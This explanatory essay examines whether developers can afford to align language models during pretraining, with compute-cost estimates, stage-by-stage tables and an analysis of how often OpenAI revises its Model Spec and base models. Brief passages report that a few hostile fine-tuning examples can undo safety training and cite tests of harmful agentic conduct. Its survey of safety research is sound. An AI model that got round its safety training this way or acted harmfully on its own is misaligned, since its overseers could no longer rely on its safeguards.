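# Iteration cost as an obstacle to aligning language models during pretraining

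## The stages of training and the argument from cost

A large language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a text. By choosing one fragment after another, it can write an essay, answer a question or operate other software. Alignment means getting such a model to behave as its developers intend, for instance by refusing to help build a bomb and not deceiving its users. Developers do most of this work late, once the model has most of its knowledge and general ability. Several research groups think they should start earlier, during the long first stage of training. The practical objection is iteration cost, meaning the computing power, calendar time and repeated later work that a developer needs to make one change to training and see its effect.

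### From random numbers to an assistant

A model consists of parameters, adjustable numbers that determine how a passage turns into a prediction. Small language models have hundreds of millions of them and large ones hundreds of billions or more. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The parameters start out random. Training software then takes a passage, checks what probability the model gave to the token that really came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly so that this probability rises. The quantity it tries to lower is the loss, which for one token is

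−log p(next token | preceding text)

With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.7 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the probability was 0.01.

Pretraining applies this procedure to a very large body of web pages, scientific papers, code and other text. *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of openly documented models, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for this stage. In midtraining, which comes next, the model still predicts text, but from a smaller and more carefully chosen selection that may include documents another model has written for the purpose. The Olmo models had 100 billion tokens of midtraining, then another 50 or 100 billion to accustom them to long documents. The border between these stages is not sharp. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, count the final 50 billion of their 550 billion tokens as midtraining and mention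 a debate over whether it is a distinct stage. Two of the models in *K2-Horizon* (2026) went through four midtraining stages each.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text well but has no settled role. If someone types a question, the model may answer it or produce more questions, as if the first came from an exam paper. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in several steps.

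Supervised fine-tuning comes first. The model trains on example conversations, and the loss has the same form as in pretraining but now measures how well the model predicts a good answer given a prompt. Teaching material from the University of New Mexico describes this step as structurally similar to pretraining, with fundamentally different data. The datasets are also far smaller. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that public fine-tuning datasets grew from about 10 million tokens (Alpaca) to about 500 million (Tülu 3) and then to some 10 billion (OpenThoughts 3). Even the largest of these is less than 0.2% of the size of Olmo 3's pretraining data.

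Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model has judged better. In the classic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict these judgments and use its scores as a reward. A simpler method, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model on the pairs directly. Stanford University's *Appendix A. Guest Lecture* points out that the simpler method gives up repeatedly sampling the current model, labelling its new failures and retraining on them.

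In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts and the training software reinforces those that score well. The score can come from a model of human preferences or from an automatic check, such as running a program against its tests.

The developer saves the model's parameters at intervals as checkpoints, and each stage of training starts from the checkpoint that the previous stage produced. This matters for the argument from cost because a developer who dislikes the result of a late stage can reload the checkpoint from just before it and try again, whereas changing an early stage means repeating every later stage as well.

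### Putting intended behaviour into words and then into training

A behavioural specification is a developer's written account of how its model should behave. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the Model Spec combines a fairly small set of hard rules with a larger set of defaults, and that users and outside developers can override only the defaults. A hard rule forbids helping someone make a bomb. The policy against abuse is a default, so a user who asks for a comic roasting can generally get one. Short examples show what the model should and shouldn't do. When someone asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it, and raising the ethics of the business first counts as a violation.

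A written specification has no effect on a model's parameters until developers convert it into training data. The most direct way is to write demonstrations, which are prompts paired with answers that follow the rules. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, went through the whole cycle at OpenAI. They wrote position statements on eight categories of sensitive topics and hired a professional writer to answer questions in keeping with them. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the answers, scored the results, and added questions for the categories where the models did poorly. The final dataset had 80 questions, ten of them added this way. Human raters, who did not know which model had written each answer, found the fine-tuned models' answers closer to the position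 statements than the original models' answers, and the effect was largest in the largest models. On most tests of general ability, the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model scored within 1% of the original.

Solaiman and Dennison's fine-tuning data consists of eighty answers, none longer than 340 words, so anyone who disagrees with one of the position statements can rewrite the answers and run the fine-tuning again. One reason they gave for their method is that desirable behaviour differs between applications, and training a large model from scratch for each "is not scalable". Small sets of demonstrations remain effective in more recent work. Anthropic reports that training on a small collection of chats, in which the model advises a user on an ethical dilemma, reduced harmful conduct to zero in a test where the model itself faces the dilemma and acts through software tools.

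### The argument from iteration cost

The remark about scalability has since grown into a fuller argument. It has three premises:

1. A change to pretraining costs far more than a change to post-training.
2. Developers replace base models seldom, whereas they revise intended behaviour often and discover faults late.
3. Few controlled comparisons exist to show which early change works.

So developers put safety in post-training.

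The cost premise rests on the chain of checkpoints. An article from O'Reilly, the technology publisher, describes how teams prepare for a large pretraining run. They carry out thousands of smaller experiments on data, architecture and settings, and move up to perhaps ten times the computing budget once they trust a configuration. The full run is too expensive and slow to iterate on, so they get roughly one attempt. Post-training has historically been so much smaller that a team could try many versions. That contrast may be weakening. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) observe in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* that laboratories already run reinforcement learning with computing power comparable to that of pretraining. Redoing a reinforcement learning stage of that size would be expensive, although redoing a batch of demonstrations is still cheap.

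OpenAI usually writes its Model Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead of the present, and concedes that training can lag behind the updates. It also notes that faults can come to light late because real use contains a long tail of odd situations that only show up at scale. By the time a model has millions of users, its pretraining is over. A fix that works only in pretraining has to wait for the next base model, while a fix in post-training can go into the next update. This is a stronger argument against using pretraining to teach specific rules than against using it to teach values that nobody expects to revise.

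Comparisons are scarce partly because they are expensive. To learn whether an early change works, researchers need an ablation, that is, two or more training runs that differ only in that change. Ideally they repeat each run with several seeds (random starting points), because even runs on the same recipe differ slightly. Few can afford this. Tice and colleagues, who describe their work as the first controlled study of how talk about AI in pretraining data affects a model's alignment, could not afford multiple seeds. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) used only one seed for most of its conditions for the same reason, although it dealt with the cheaper middle stage. Some obvious questions also went untested for years. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), all earlier work on safety in pretraining had applied its measures uniformly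 from the start, so nobody had checked whether the timing mattered.

Evidence is scarce partly because runs are expensive, so a cheaper way to experiment would weaken both the first premise and the third. It would do less to weaken the second, because even a developer who knew exactly what works in pretraining would still find faults after the run had ended.

The argument concerns what a developer can afford to try and correct, and doesn't imply that early alignment would work less well. Someone could accept every premise and still believe that values instilled from the first token would hold best. OpenAI's own researchers have come close to that position. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, Tomek Korbak and colleagues trained a model on stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, with little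 benefit in realistic tests. They said they chose midtraining because such interventions are "easier to derisk than pretraining interventions and therefore more likely to be adopted", but acknowledged that earlier interventions might be better at shaping tendencies that last through reinforcement learning.

*The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from Hugging Face, a company that trains open models, calls a change "derisked" when tests show that it improves a target ability or brings some other real benefit, such as speed, without hurting performance beyond limits the team has set in advance. The guide's rule is never to change anything without such a test, so an alignment method that is expensive to test starts at a disadvantage even if it works well.

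### Why start early at all

The case for accepting the expense of aligning a model during pretraining is that post-training can be shallow and can wear off. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) collects evidence that fine-tuning on as few as ten hostile examples can undo a model's safety training, and that this training seems to act mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a possible mechanism, which they call elasticity. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive that further fine-tuning worsens a model's fit to each earlier body of data in inverse proportion to the size of that body. If the pretraining data are a thousand times larger than the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data deteriorates roughly a thousand times faster than the fit to the pretraining data. They tested this by fine-tuning two models, of 2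 and 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of bad behaviour. Models given more good examples behaved better at first, but their behaviour then worsened faster before levelling off. In other models, the effect was stronger at larger sizes and after more pretraining.

This shows that late training is fragile, at least in small models. It does not show that early training is robust, and the evidence on that is mixed. Minder and colleagues placed short moral reflections throughout the pretraining text of a 3-billion-parameter model. The model's advantage in moral dilemmas persisted after further training on chemistry, but its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training) decayed, as it did in every other model they tested. Ji and colleagues accept both the diagnosis and the argument from cost, since they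 regard cleaning the pretraining data as effective but "not cost-effective".

### Other explanations for the same habit

Iteration cost is not the only reason a developer might have for leaving safety to post-training, and the others would call for different remedies.

Assistant behaviour is easiest to define in dialogue. The lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* notes that pretraining optimises next-token prediction, not assistant behaviour, and that people can often judge whether an aim has been met more easily than they can write the aim as a formula. For example, most people can tell which of two backflips is better, but few could write an equation for a good one. A rule such as "answer the tobacco question without a sermon" also presupposes a user who asks and an assistant who replies, and ordinary web text mostly contains neither.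 Minder and colleagues wrote an assistant into the pretraining text, but choices in risky dilemmas improved only when the later chat training matched the character they had written. Dialogue training therefore seems hard to do without, whatever is done in pretraining.

Another explanation is that separate teams own the stages, and safety staff work on the part they control. The public evidence for this is thin. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* places a team for early interventions within the company's Safety Systems group and lists Training among the groups it collaborates with, which is consistent with divided ownership. But the advertisement does not show why safety staff work on particular stages, and the team's existence suggests that the division is not absolute. Iteration cost is also relevant here, since one of the team's tasks is to evaluate and reduce risk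 "without waiting for full-scale training runs".

The fear of capability losses is better documented. Pretraining teams tune their data carefully, and additions that sound harmless can backfire. Hugging Face gives the example of scientific papers, which look like ideal training material but can make small models worse. Tice and colleagues measured how adding documents about well-behaved AI affected capability. The average score across seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when the documents were present throughout pretraining, and to 47% when they were added only near the end. Some individual scores fell further. With the documents present throughout, scores dropped from 85% to 74% on an easy science test and from 66% to 55% on a test of physical common sense. Tice and colleagues call the overall loss minimal, and they point out that the original data mix had been tuned on several of these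 benchmarks. With one run per recipe, they could not say how much of the difference was chance. They also argue that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when it is simple to add and reduces capability only slightly. A team whose model competes on these scores might well consider an eleven-point drop more serious.

This fear has a lot to do with iteration cost. If pretraining runs were cheap, a team could repeat the comparison with ten seeds, adjust the mix and find out whether the loss was real. Cheap runs would weaken the other two explanations much less, because rules about conversations would still be easiest to teach in conversations, and the people responsible for safety would still work in a different part of the company.

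## What one change costs at each stage

The first premise is that a change to pretraining costs far more than a change to post-training, which holds much better for some changes than for others. Developers usually count compute in chip-hours, but calendar time depends on how many chips run at once. A job that needs ten thousand chip-hours takes more than a year on one chip and ten hours on a thousand.

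### Why later stages have to run again

Training software calculates each adjustment to a model's parameters from their current values. Suppose a developer has pretrained a model and taught it to converse, then decides that the pretraining data should have contained more stories about honest AI systems. Pretraining again with those stories produces different parameters, and the adjustments from the old conversation training may not have the same effect on them. The developer can reuse the example conversations but has to train on them again. In reinforcement learning, the data also become outdated, because the model learns from its own attempts and a changed model makes different ones.

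If the stages cost C₁, C₂, … Cₙ in order, a change at stage k therefore costs

Cₖ + Cₖ₊₁ + … + Cₙ

An earlier change never costs less than a later one. How much more it costs depends on the relative sizes of the stages.

This sum is the cost of a second attempt, which a developer needs if the documents added before pretraining turn out to be the wrong ones. Including the right documents the first time adds very little to the cost of pretraining. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, documents about well-behaved AI made up about 1% of the training tokens and so used about 1% of the compute.

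### Counting the operations

The usual estimate of the arithmetic in a training run is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This estimate omits part of the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the passage. Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts.

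Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens:

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (550 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

They report that each run used about 20,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, a chip for data centres. The two figures imply that each chip carried out about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is a third of its theoretical peak, within the range of 15% to 35% that Denain and Wu (2026) assume for pretraining in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They also assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, at which one of these runs would cost $30,000 to $60,000.

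Most of that money pays for the first 500 billion tokens. If compute is proportional to tokens, the 50 billion tokens of midtraining take about 1,800 H100-hours. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since this stage used passages up to eight times as long. Tice and colleagues also tried adding their documents in an extra stage of continued pretraining on 1 billion tokens, half of them synthetic and half repeated from midtraining. At the same rate, this stage takes about 36 H100-hours.

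Every variant then went through the same post-training. Supervised fine-tuning covered about 4 billion tokens, which took roughly 145 H100-hours by the same scaling. Preference training used 270,000 pairs of answers. If each answer with its prompt ran to 1,000 tokens, which is a guess, that stage took about another 25 H100-hours. The table adds up the H100-hours a second attempt would take at each point. All its figures are estimates derived from the reported 20,000 hours.

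| Stage that changes | H100-hours for that stage | H100-hours to repeat later stages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 500 billion tokens | 18,200 | 2,000 | 20,200 |
| Midtraining, 50 billion tokens | 1,800 | 170 | 2,000 |
| Continued pretraining, 1 billion tokens | 36 | 170 | 210 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 4 billion tokens | 145 | 25 | 170 |
| Preference training, 270,000 pairs | 25 | none | 25 |

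Moving a change from pretraining to midtraining cuts its cost by a factor of ten, and moving it on to continued pretraining cuts it by a factor of about a hundred. Counting tokens alone would suggest a factor of 550 for the second move, but most of the cost of continued pretraining comes from the post-training that has to follow. In this experiment, a late change to the text that the model learns to predict costs only about a fifth more than a change to the fine-tuning data. Iteration cost is therefore an obstacle here to changes made at the start of pretraining, but much less of one to changes made at the end.

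Producing the documents also takes compute. Tice and colleagues had six other models write nearly 15 million of them, about 11 billion tokens. A developer who revises the intended behaviour may have to generate new ones. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter of the model writing it. If the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model had written all 500 million synthetic tokens for the continued pretraining, it would have needed about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, compared with 4.1 × 10¹⁹ for the training itself. Chips are less efficient at generating text than at training on it, so the writing might well have taken longer than the training, perhaps 90 H100-hours at a tenth of the peak speed. Producing the data therefore accounts for a large part of the compute needed for a late change, and post-training on synthetic conversations also requires this step.

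### The largest runs

Commercial training runs are far larger. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, some 22,000 times as many as one of Tice and colleagues' runs. It also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Costs have grown more slowly because chips have improved. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, puts the most expensive run at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. These estimates include energy and the price of the hardware spread over its working life, but not salaries. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that research staff account for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing a frontier model.

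The record holder may not be typical. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, adds that some had used considerably fewer. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum user reports that McCandlish clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. Because the disclosure covers only most of the models, the biggest may have used more.

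At the chip speed of Tice and colleagues' run, 10²⁶ operations take about 88 million H100-hours, which would cost $130 million to $260 million at the prices Denain and Wu assume. That is an enormous sum for a university, but Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that presumably goes on serving customers, but repeating such a run would still cost less than 3% of the quarter's total. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. For companies of this size, money alone is a weak reason never to repeat a pretraining run.

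Time is a better one. Epoch AI looked at 38 models that ranked among the five largest by compute when they appeared, and found that training time has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It expects the growth to stop at around nine months, for a reason that a little calculus makes clear. A developer who wants a model by a fixed date can start early and train for longer, or wait and start with better algorithms and chips. If algorithms and chips together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length T that ends on the fixed date achieves an effective amount of training proportional to

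T × e^(−gT)

which is greatest at T = 1/g. Epoch AI takes algorithms to improve threefold a year and chips, per dollar, by 1.35 times, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4, and the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On its central estimate, frontier runs will reach that limit in May 2027. Extrapolating backwards gives about seven months for the end of 2026.

Seven months may be too long for many models. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 37 days on 100,000 H100s at the speed above, if the chips did nothing else. The best run length also gets shorter as algorithms improve faster, and is under six months if they improve sixfold a year, the upper end of Epoch AI's range. McCandlish attributes many recent gains in capability to better algorithms and expects AI to speed up the search for them. If so, runs may become shorter, which would reduce the time a second attempt takes.

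But even a delay of weeks matters when companies are racing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, disclosed that Anthropic, which he heads, had put off pretraining its next model. He gives the length of the delay as at least six weeks, from November to January, and calls it "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (passage reposted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic wanted the time mainly to better secure the model's parameters and improve its alignment. So at least one company will delay a run to improve alignment. Repeating a finished run would take about as long as this delay in the best case and several times as long in the worst, and competitors would already have seen the first result.

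### What developers spend before the final run

A released model's final training run is a small part of what a developer spends on research computing. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and only about $500 million of it on the final runs of models it released. They then checked whether the split was similar at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending when they went public in Hong Kong. They estimated the number of operations used to train each company's published models, converted it to dollars, and compared the result with the company's spending over the preceding months. Final runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million in research compute spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training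 cost is especially uncertain.

The companies spent the rest on experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models they never released. Chip utilisation is usually lower in this kind of work, so final runs probably account for a larger share of actual computing operations than of spending.

The large experimental budget could weaken the argument from cost, because developers already pay for a great deal of iteration, most of it short of a full run, and alignment researchers could use some of it. But a proposed change to pretraining has to get through those experiments before it reaches the final run, so the change costs more than the final run alone. Denain and Wu's figures don't show which effect matters more, because they don't divide the experiments between pretraining and post-training.

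### The growth of reinforcement learning

The idea that post-training takes little compute dates from a time when it was a tiny fraction of pretraining. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports the compute used for InstructGPT, OpenAI's version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback to follow instructions. Pretraining the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each of which is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. Supervised fine-tuning of a model that size took 4.9, and reinforcement learning took 60. Alignment training therefore used 1.8% as much compute as pretraining, and redoing everything from pretraining onward would have taken 57 times as much compute as repeating post-training alone.

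The gap was even wider for DeepSeek-V3. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) lists 2.66 million chip-hours for pretraining and 5,000 for post-training, or 0.2% of the pretraining figure. Pretraining took nearly two months on the company's cluster of 2,048 chips. Post-training would have taken about two and a half hours if it had used the whole cluster.

Then developers found that reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable answers could make models much more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Developers began to use more compute for this kind of training. By late 2025 DeepSeek reported that post-training its V3.2 model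 had taken more than 10% as much compute as pretraining it, and xAI described the reinforcement learning behind Grok 4 as on the scale of pretraining.

It is hard to tell how far the trend has gone elsewhere, because laboratories usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons and McCandlish's disclosure gives a single upper limit for all stages combined. The pressure seems to be upward, though. Lorica notes Anthropic's warning that limiting pretraining, which OpenAI has proposed as a way to pace the industry, would push laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning.

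Let r be the cost of post-training as a fraction of the cost of pretraining. Starting again from pretraining then costs

1 + 1/r

times as much as repeating post-training. The ratio was 57 for InstructGPT and more than 500 for DeepSeek-V3. It is at most 11 for DeepSeek-V3.2, and it falls to 2 when the stages are equal.

Counting operations understates how much chip time reinforcement learning takes. The model writes its attempts token by token, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Denain and Wu assume that chips run at 5% to 20% of their peak in this stage, and at 1% to 10% in the appendix that describes their simulation. At the middle of each range, an operation in reinforcement learning takes between two and seven times as much chip time as one in pretraining. A laboratory that uses a third as many operations for reinforcement learning as for pretraining may already be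 spending about the same amount on each stage.

By this measure, the cost gap between pretraining and post-training is narrowing, at least at some laboratories, because post-training has become more expensive. This doesn't make a pretraining run any cheaper to repeat, but it removes part of the reason for preferring post-training, since a developer can no longer assume that redoing it from the beginning is a minor expense.

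### A full post-training run and a small patch

Developers can usually fix a fault in a model's behaviour without redoing post-training from the beginning, by training the finished model a little further on examples of the right behaviour. Such a patch takes very little compute. Solaiman and Dennison's 80 answers, at no more than 340 words each, come to at most about 36,000 tokens. One pass through them with a 175-billion-parameter model takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations, which an H100 at the speed above would complete in two minutes, if the model fitted on one. InstructGPT's post-training, on a model of the same size, took about 150,000 times as much compute. Both count as changes to post-training, but the compute needed for a small patch is not evidence that more thorough post-training would need equally little.

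Testing a patch can easily take more computing than making it. Tice and colleagues' test of misaligned choices has 4,174 questions, each asked in eight formats. If a question averages 300 tokens, one round of the test takes about 90 times as much computing as one training pass through Solaiman and Dennison's answers with a model of the same size. A developer would run many such tests and would want people to look at the results. A change at any stage needs these checks, so they add to the work of a patch without making a new pretraining run any more attractive.

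A patch can also be applied at the end of training, without repeating the earlier stages. This advantage grows as the reinforcement learning stage gets larger. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code as well as to be helpful, honest and harmless. A developer who wants to change something before that stage must therefore repeat the coding and science training, even if the change concerns only honesty.

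Lengthy reinforcement learning greatly reduces the relative saving from making a change late in pretraining. Suppose Tice and colleagues had followed their 20,000-hour runs with reinforcement learning that took another 20,000 hours. A new attempt would then take about 40,000 hours from the first token, about 22,000 from midtraining, and just over 20,000 from continued pretraining. Waiting until the end of pretraining would reduce the hours by a factor of two instead of a hundred, while a patch after reinforcement learning would still take minutes. As reinforcement learning grows, the gap between pretraining and a full post-training run narrows, but the gap between a patch and any earlier change widens.

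This calculation counts all of the later training as part of the cost of the change, which is fair if the developer would otherwise have left the model alone. If the developer is about to run post-training for a new release anyway, it can add a billion tokens of continued pretraining beforehand and pay only for those tokens, the documents and the tests. Similarly, adding 1% more data to a pretraining run that hasn't started raises its cost by about 1%. The practical cost of a change therefore depends a great deal on how soon the next run of each kind is due.

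## How often base models are replaced and how often intended behaviour is revised

The second premise is that developers rarely replace base models, but revise intended behaviour often and discover faults late. They publish dates for many of the revisions and some of the faults, but almost none for base models, so outsiders must infer when a base model has been replaced.

### New names and new base models

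Model names are not a reliable guide to whether the base model has changed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, which log changes to the models in ChatGPT, describe a January 2025 update to GPT-4o that moved the end of its training data from November 2023 to June 2024. OpenAI must have either trained the model further on newer text or put a different base model under the same name, but the notes don't specify which. System cards, the safety documents that accompany a release, are not much more informative. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers GPT-5.2, doesn't name a base model and describes the training data only as information from the public internet, from partners, and from users and trainers.

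The best evidence so far dates from November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of the company's base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At those rates, it fell by roughly 0.07 in the first three years or so and by 0.12 in the next nine months.

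The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out how little the loss differs between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI must still have replaced its base model during that time, so a flat loss curve doesn't rule out a new base model. GPT-4o has a different tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) from GPT-4, and changing the tokenizer normally requires a new pretraining run.

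OpenAI presented GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as a step forward in scaling up pretraining, and its loss was about as low as that of GPT-5.5, released more than a year later. But GPT-5.2's loss was higher again, near GPT-4's. OpenAI had apparently trained a better base model but didn't build its next main models on it, and it removed GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT in June 2026. For alignment, how often a new base model goes into general use matters more than how many a company trains.

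The published figures imply that a new base model appeared roughly every four to ten months on average. The longer interval assumes six base models in about four years, namely GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, the improved model of early 2026 and GPT-6.2. This count treats the last two as separate pretraining runs, as their losses suggest. The shorter interval assumes that each of the 13 models had its own run. OpenAI released nine new numbered versions between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6.2 in November 2026, or one every 1.7 months. At that pace, each base model would underlie two to six versions.

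These limits are loose. Mowshowitz notes that the sample of code is small. He also notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help distinguish larger runs from better methods.

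The pace has also been much less even than the average suggests. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the flat stretch to OpenAI's failure to scale up pretraining for two years. That ended around March 2026 with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, and that the largest runs take three to four months. These are an outsider's estimates, and OpenAI has not published the dates that would confirm them.

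Even less is public about Anthropic. Kaplan published the company's loss curve in December 2026, remarking that laboratories rarely share such data, but outsiders still have to guess which Claude models share a base. dprkay (2026) noticed in *dprkay's Shortform*, also on LessWrong, that two unnamed models in METR's chart of Anthropic's progress had the same dates as public models and scored within two points of them. dprkay infers that each pair is two checkpoints of one pretrained model, which is plausible but based on very little evidence.

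### Revisions of the written rules

The Model Spec's history is much easier to follow. OpenAI published the first version in 2024. Its public repository dates the second to 12 February 2025, and the release notes list four more by August 2026.

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 12 February 2025 | Major rewrite around a five-level chain of command |
| 12 September 2025 | New order of authority; principles for agents that act in the world |
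| 27 October 2025 | Guidance on delusions and mania; new section on users' ties to other people |
| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| 18 August 2026 | More on relationships with teenagers and on false premises; outdated guidance removed |

The average interval between revisions is 138 days, or about four and a half months. But three of the revisions came within 14 weeks in the autumn of 2025, and the next came eight months later. OpenAI may also have made other, smaller changes, since it said early on that it would not write a blog post for every update.

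Some of these revisions would have made earlier training wrong, not just incomplete. One changed the chain of command, which determines whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* treats the chain of command as one of three specifications that the February 2025 version in effect contains, alongside rules for safety and performance. OpenAI's highest rules previously had the same authority as system messages, the instructions that set up a conversation. The September 2025 revision placed those rules above system messages, so a model that had thoroughly learned the old order would have resolved some conflicts between the two incorrectly.

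Other revisions covered new ChatGPT capabilities. After releasing an agent that could act on a user's behalf, OpenAI added principles that agents should keep within an agreed scope and prefer reversible actions. OpenAI lists new products among the regular causes of revision, along with public feedback, problems noticed internally and policy changes.

Rules can also become unnecessary. The Model Spec once advised models to show their working before answering a hard calculation, but OpenAI found that newer models learn to do this through reinforcement learning. The August 2026 revision removed guidance meant for earlier models. Anyone who had put this advice in a pretraining corpus would have spent effort teaching a habit that later models learned without it.

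The number of revisions is still an imperfect measure of how often a model needs new training. Some edits only clarify the wording. OpenAI can also change behaviour without training, as it did in January 2026 when it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by editing the system prompt, a text that the model receives before every conversation. And OpenAI sometimes changes the model before it revises the Model Spec. On 3 October 2025, it updated GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress, more than three weeks before it added the guidance on delusions and mania to the Model Spec.

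Anthropic has changed its constitution in larger steps. The version it published in May 2023 was a list of short principles, some adapted from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a much longer document that gives reasons for the intended behaviour. An interval of almost three years would suit pretraining far better than one of four and a half months. But the replacement was so thorough that synthetic documents quoting the old principles would have needed rewriting, even where the underlying values, such as honesty, had stayed the same.

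### How long a revision waits

Suppose a developer starts pretraining a new base model every T months, and each run takes L months. A revision that arrives just before a run starts can affect a finished base model after L months. One that arrives just after the start has to wait for the next run, which makes T + L months. If a revision is equally likely to arrive at any time, the average wait is

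T/2 + L

This assumes that developers cannot change a run once it has started, which is not strictly true, because they can alter the data partway through.

With gw's estimates, T is about 5.5 months and L about 3.5, so the average wait is 6.3 months. For the slow period before Spud, T = 24 months is a reasonable assumption, which gives an average wait of 15.5 months.

GPT-6 Astra gives another estimate of L. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis lists the model's knowledge cutoff as April 2026 on its page *GPT-6 Astra*. The model came out on 3 September, when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about its test results, so the release came between four and five months after the newest training text. That period includes post-training and testing, but a whole run could take longer, since OpenAI may have added the newest text only near its end.

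A revision that needs only post-training can go into the next numbered version, and these versions appear every 1.7 months on average. Assuming that training and testing the change take one month, the formula gives a wait of 1.9 months. The last column of the table divides each wait by 4.5 months, the average interval between revisions of the Model Spec.

| Case | T (months) | L (months) | Average wait (months) | New revisions during the wait |
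|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow period before Spud | 24 | 3.5 | 15.5 | 3.4 |
| From Spud to GPT-6.2 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Same interval, L from GPT-6 Astra | 5.5 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Post-training only | 1.7 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.4 |

Even at the faster pace of 2026, OpenAI would on average have revised the Model Spec again before the previous revision had reached a base model. OpenAI writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour at most about three months ahead, which is shorter than gw's estimate for the run alone. To teach it in pretraining, OpenAI would have to write it much further in advance or accept that base models learn an old version. That version would be L months old when pretraining ended and L + T months old when the next base model was ready, so its average age would also be T/2 + L.

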